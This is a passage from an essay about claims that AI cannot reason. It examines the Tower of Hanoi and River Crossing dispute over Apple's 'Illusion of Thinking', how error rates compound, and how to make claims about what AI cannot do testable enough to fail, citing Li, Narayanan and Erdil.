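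0.3 + 0.7 × (1/7)⁵ ≈ 0.30

A system without the ability fails five times in a row about 90% of the time, so the probability that a system has the ability after five failures is 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.90), or 25%. The first failure had already lowered it to 29%, and the next four hardly changed it because they added little new information. After a few failures, a tester therefore learns more by changing the setup than by repeating the same test.

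### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025 researchers at Apple published a long series of failures that many people took as proof of a limit. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested models that write out their reasoning before answering. They used four puzzles whose size they could increase without changing the rules:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, and never puts a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves.
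- In Checker Jumping, two rows of *n* checkers swap places by sliding and jumping, which takes at least (*n* + 1)² − 1 moves.
- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too.
- In Blocks World, the solver rearranges stacks of blocks.

A program checked every move. Ordinary models matched or beat reasoning models on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both scored almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. They also wrote less reasoning as they neared that point, although they had plenty of room for more. Giving them the solution method in advance did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be running into "fundamental barriers to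 generalizable reasoning".

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus was less cautious in *A Knockout Blow for LLMs*, published in Communications of the ACM. He pointed out that Herbert Simon had solved the Tower of Hanoi with AI in 1957, and concluded that models like Claude and o3 had only a remote chance of reaching AGI.

The most damaging objection came from *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a comment written largely by Claude Opus. Apple's River Crossing tests included puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that held three people. These puzzles have no solution, but Apple's program marked the models as failing when they didn't solve them.

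Lawsen also blamed limits on output. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write up to 64,000 tokens, the chunks in which models handle text. A 13-disk puzzle takes 8,191 moves, or about 82,000 tokens at about 10 tokens per move. Claude could not have written out that answer, but a model with a 100,000-token limit could have. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, they nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials.

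The output limit does not explain the collapse at eight disks, because the solution takes 255 moves and only about 2,550 tokens. Lawsen acknowledged that most models failed well before the limit, and suggested that they had chosen to stop. One had written that it would stop "to avoid making this too long". The software engineer Sean Goedecke found that DeepSeek-R1's output included complaints about the tedium even with few disks. He argued that the test could not show whether a model was able to finish a long sequence, because the model did not try.

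In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with more than five pairs. They said that River Crossing's dynamics change at six pairs, but at that size the puzzle can't be solved with the boat they had provided. They did have a good answer to the charge that models merely stopped early. In Hanoi puzzles with eight disks, the first illegal move typically came about 40 moves into the solution, and stopping early doesn't explain why a model would put a large disk on a small one.

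They also defended not letting models write programs. Programs for the Tower of Hanoi are standard exercises that models have probably seen in training, so producing one is weak evidence of reasoning. In terms of the probability example, the fluke rate is high. They compared the restriction to a mathematics exam, in which the teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student can find it without software.

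Neither side tested people. Marcus conceded that many people also make mistakes on the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, and said this is why we invented computers. That is a good reason to expect more from a machine, but people's mistakes weaken the test as evidence that models lack something people have.

### A small error rate can look like a collapse

The sudden fall in scores seemed to show that models had reached the end of their abilities. But a constant error rate also produces a sudden fall when each extra disk doubles the number of moves. If a model gets 99% of moves right, independently of each other, its chance of a perfect solution is 0.99 raised to the number of moves:

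| Disks | Moves | Chance of a perfect solution |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% |

Commenters quoted in *Give Me a Reason(ing Model)* made this point at the time. Shojaee and colleagues replied that DeepSeek-R1 collapsed even when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. This rules out random word choice as the cause, but a model can make mistakes without any randomness.

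A constant error rate doesn't explain everything, however. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got more than 100 moves into the 10-disk puzzle but made a mistake within 50 moves on the 12-disk one, although the rules are the same. The model may have worked less carefully because the 12-disk puzzle needs a longer answer, which would fit Goedecke's observation.

A later study overlooks how much a constant error rate can explain. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, on nine kinds of puzzle and again found abrupt falls in accuracy. It argues that a system that really follows a method should get worse gradually, so an abrupt fall suggests shallow pattern-matching. But it also gives the formula behind the table above, which produces an abrupt fall whatever causes the errors.

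### How later systems did

Other researchers soon separated the valid results from the invalid ones. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) gave Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro only River Crossing puzzles that have a solution. They found that the number of pairs had been a poor measure of difficulty. The model reliably solved a puzzle with 100 pairs and a boat for four, while the hardest puzzles had only four or five pairs and a boat for three, which leaves very few safe crossings.

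The Tower of Hanoi result held up better. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked for only a few moves at a time to rule out answer length as the cause, and Gemini still began to fail at around eight disks. In *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks*, Su, Marques and colleagues (2025) let Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek V3.1 make one move at a time and showed them the new position after each move. The models collapsed even earlier than before, often because they went in loops, but each result came from a single run.

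Some later results were better. GPT-5-mini solved 73% of a range of Hanoi puzzles in *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025). But *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) supplied the method and relabelled ten disks at random, so that models could not use a memorised solution, and accuracy still collapsed as the number of requested moves grew.

The largest improvement came from changing the system around the model. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) solved the 20-disk Tower of Hanoi puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a mistake. They handled each move separately, calling a fairly small model repeatedly until one answer led by a set number of votes. Suppose each vote is right 99% of the time and only one wrong answer is possible. With a required lead of *k* votes, the chance of choosing the wrong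 move is about (0.01 / 0.99)^*k*. A lead of three votes gives about a 34% chance of completing all the moves correctly, and a lead of four gives about 99%.

Voting works only if the errors are independent. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, found that errors in Checker Jumping are not. Models got almost every step right, but on a few hard steps they gave a wrong answer more than half the time, so adding votes made the wrong answer more certain to win. These steps differed from model to model, so they were not simply the hardest parts of the puzzle. Pushkin and Abbé had the model look eight moves ahead whenever its votes disagreed. This let OpenAI's o4-mini solve puzzles with 13 checkers on each side, compared with 11 when it worked on each move in isolation.

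Shojaee and colleagues were right that the reasoning models of 2025 could not reliably carry out a long series of simple steps on their own, even when they had the method. Their critics were right that some of the puzzles were impossible, that a solution's length is a poor measure of its difficulty, and that the results did not reveal a fundamental barrier. Seventeen months later, Claude helped produce a proof of 17 million lines. Lean could catch any false step in that proof, and Apple's tests did not allow that kind of help.

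### Turning a claim into a test

Much of this dispute could have been avoided if everyone had agreed beforehand on what "cannot reason" meant. A claim from 2026 needs the same treatment. Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, argues that the usual contrast between digital and physical tasks misses a large group of tasks that people do entirely on screens but that AI cannot reliably take over. *Metis* is a Greek word for practical knowledge that depends on context. Li says that five properties make such tasks resistant:

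- their consequences are irreversible
- they depend on relationships between people
- they apply vague or disputed rules
- opponents adapt to whatever the AI does
- a particular person has to take responsibility

Li's main example is planning treatment for a 72-year-old with stage III lung cancer and two other conditions, whose family disagrees about how aggressive the treatment should be. An oncologist can do all of this on a screen, but Li writes that AI cannot, because the most important knowledge, such as what "quality of life" means to this patient, forms during the conversation, and writing it down as rules destroys it.

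The argument about rules is weak, as Dreyfus's was, because a trained network does not need anyone to write the rules down. Li's evidence from IBM's Watson for Oncology is not much stronger. Doctors at some hospitals rejected up to half of its recommendations because they did not account for patients' other illnesses, the local supply of drugs or what insurance would cover. The problem was mostly missing facts, and Li accepts that AI can help when information is missing.

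It is also unclear what would refute the claim. Li allows individual tasks to leave the group, as simple tax preparation largely has, but says that the group itself is permanent. A success at any one task would therefore leave the general claim untouched. The following version of the cancer example could fail:

| What to specify | Example |
|---|---|
| Task | Agree on a treatment plan with a lung cancer patient who has two other conditions and a divided family |
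| Conditions | One AI system works alone by video call for up to an hour, with the patient's records and scans; actors play the patient and family |
| Human comparison | 40 oncologists handle the same cases under the same conditions |
| Success | Specialists who do not know who made the plan judge it safe, and it respects the wishes in the patient's script |
| Success rate | The system stays at least 10 percentage points below the oncologists |
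| Number of tries | 400 different cases, each handled once by the system and once by an oncologist |
| Date | No system does better than this before 31 December 2028 |

The script should reveal some of the patient's wishes only to someone who asks or notices a hint, because Li thinks AI will fail here. The two setups for ARC-AGI-3 showed that the conditions matter as much as the task. The number of tries also matters, because small samples are noisy. If the system and the oncologists both succeed about 80% of the time, the measured gap between them could easily be off by 16 points with 50 cases each, but by only about 5 or 6 points with 400.

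Li could fairly object that an actor's wishes are already in a script, whereas a real patient works them out while talking. A later trial could meet this objection by using real patients, having a doctor approve every plan, and asking the patients months later whether the plan suited them. A defender might instead say that no conversation with a machine could count, because a machine cannot be sincere. That claim is about inner experience, like Jefferson's about sonnets, so no trial can test it.

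The general claim could also be tested by writing down the order in which it predicts machines will take over tasks, then checking that order later. Li rates 19 tasks on the five properties and says that the tasks most durably resistant to automation have at least three of them. University admissions, for example, rates high on all five, and detecting cheating by students rates high on only two. If the theory is right, machines should reliably take over detecting cheating well before admissions.

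### Not able, not permitted or not trusted

The last of Li's properties is about responsibility, not what a machine can do. Li acknowledges this and gives the example of a simple tax return, which a machine could easily complete but a person has to sign under penalty of perjury. Such a task does "resist automation", but the phrase is misleading if readers take it to mean that AI cannot do the work.

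A claim that AI cannot do a task needs evidence from tests, but whether AI is allowed to do it has to be checked against laws and professional rules, which a legislature can change without any technical progress. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's estimate of whether an offender would commit another crime. It also required them to use their own judgment, and a more accurate program would not have removed that requirement.

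Whether people trust a machine is a separate question, to be answered by observing what they do. Distrust can be well founded, as it was with Watson's recommendations, but it can also persist after a system has improved. A patient may also reasonably want a human doctor to be responsible even if a machine would choose the same treatment.

The fact that people allow or trust a machine to do something is equally poor evidence that it *can*. British courts wrongly convicted more than 900 people who ran local post offices because the Post Office trusted faulty accounting software called Horizon. In 2023 American lawyers submitted a brief that cited court cases an AI system had made up.

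### Whether to predict or adapt

Even a precise claim about what machines cannot do may not be worth making. In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, Narayanan argues that the paradox predicts nothing and that nobody needs a replacement for it. He thinks people want rules like it because they assume a breakthrough would quickly put people out of work, so society would have to prepare in advance. But new technology usually spreads slowly. Electric power took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Waymo began testing cars on public roads more than 15 years ago. That gave governments plenty of time to plan for drivers who might lose their jobs, but most did nothing until the cars were in service. Narayanan would rather people got better at adapting to technology they know is coming.

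He also thinks that believing the paradox does harm, because it leads some people to expect superhuman reasoning in science and government very soon and others to assume that robots can't improve suddenly.

His examples are machines that companies had to build and install, and software can spread much faster. Since September 2026, people have used AI to solve hundreds of open mathematical problems, so a new ability came into wide use in a research field within about three months. Mathematicians are an extreme case because they need no licence or new equipment to try a new model, and hospitals will take longer. But criminals don't need a licence either, and one person can use a new model to attack a computer network long before most businesses have started using that model. Slow average adoption therefore gives little protection against misuse.

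Waiting until a technology is certain also gives very different amounts of warning. Waymo's early tests gave more than a decade of warning, while the proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis came 45 days before the proof of the full hypothesis. Some decisions can't wait for certainty. A student who starts medical school in 2026 to become a surgeon won't finish training for more than ten years, but has to guess now what surgeons will be doing by then.

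Erdil thinks that comparisons with the brain, though imperfect, can improve such guesses when forecasters combine them with other methods, such as extrapolating recent trends. They are most useful for tasks that AI can't do at all, because a score that has always been zero has no trend to extrapolate. For example, a forecaster can extrapolate from Figure's results for tidying rooms, but has no similar results for rewiring a house. Erdil says a comparison with the brain may be the only information available in these cases.

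Nobody knows how reliable this information is. Suppose a forecaster considers two tasks equally likely to be automated first. If a signal is right 60% of the time, the forecaster should raise the probability of the task it favors from 50% to 60%. If it is right half the time, the probability should stay at 50%. Erdil's forecasts about mathematics and plumbing have held up so far, but driving fits his theory less well, and other explanations predicted the same success in mathematics. Without a measured success rate, forecasters can give the signal as much weight as they need to support what they already believed. The signal is also hardest to check for the tasks where Erdil considers it most useful, since machines may not do them for decades.

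Forecasters could test Erdil's theory on nearer-term tasks. They could list 50 pairs of tasks that machines cannot yet do, record which task in each pair should come first under the theory, and count how often that prediction is right. If they also recorded how long each new ability took to come into common use, they could use the same list to test Narayanan's claim that there is time to adapt.
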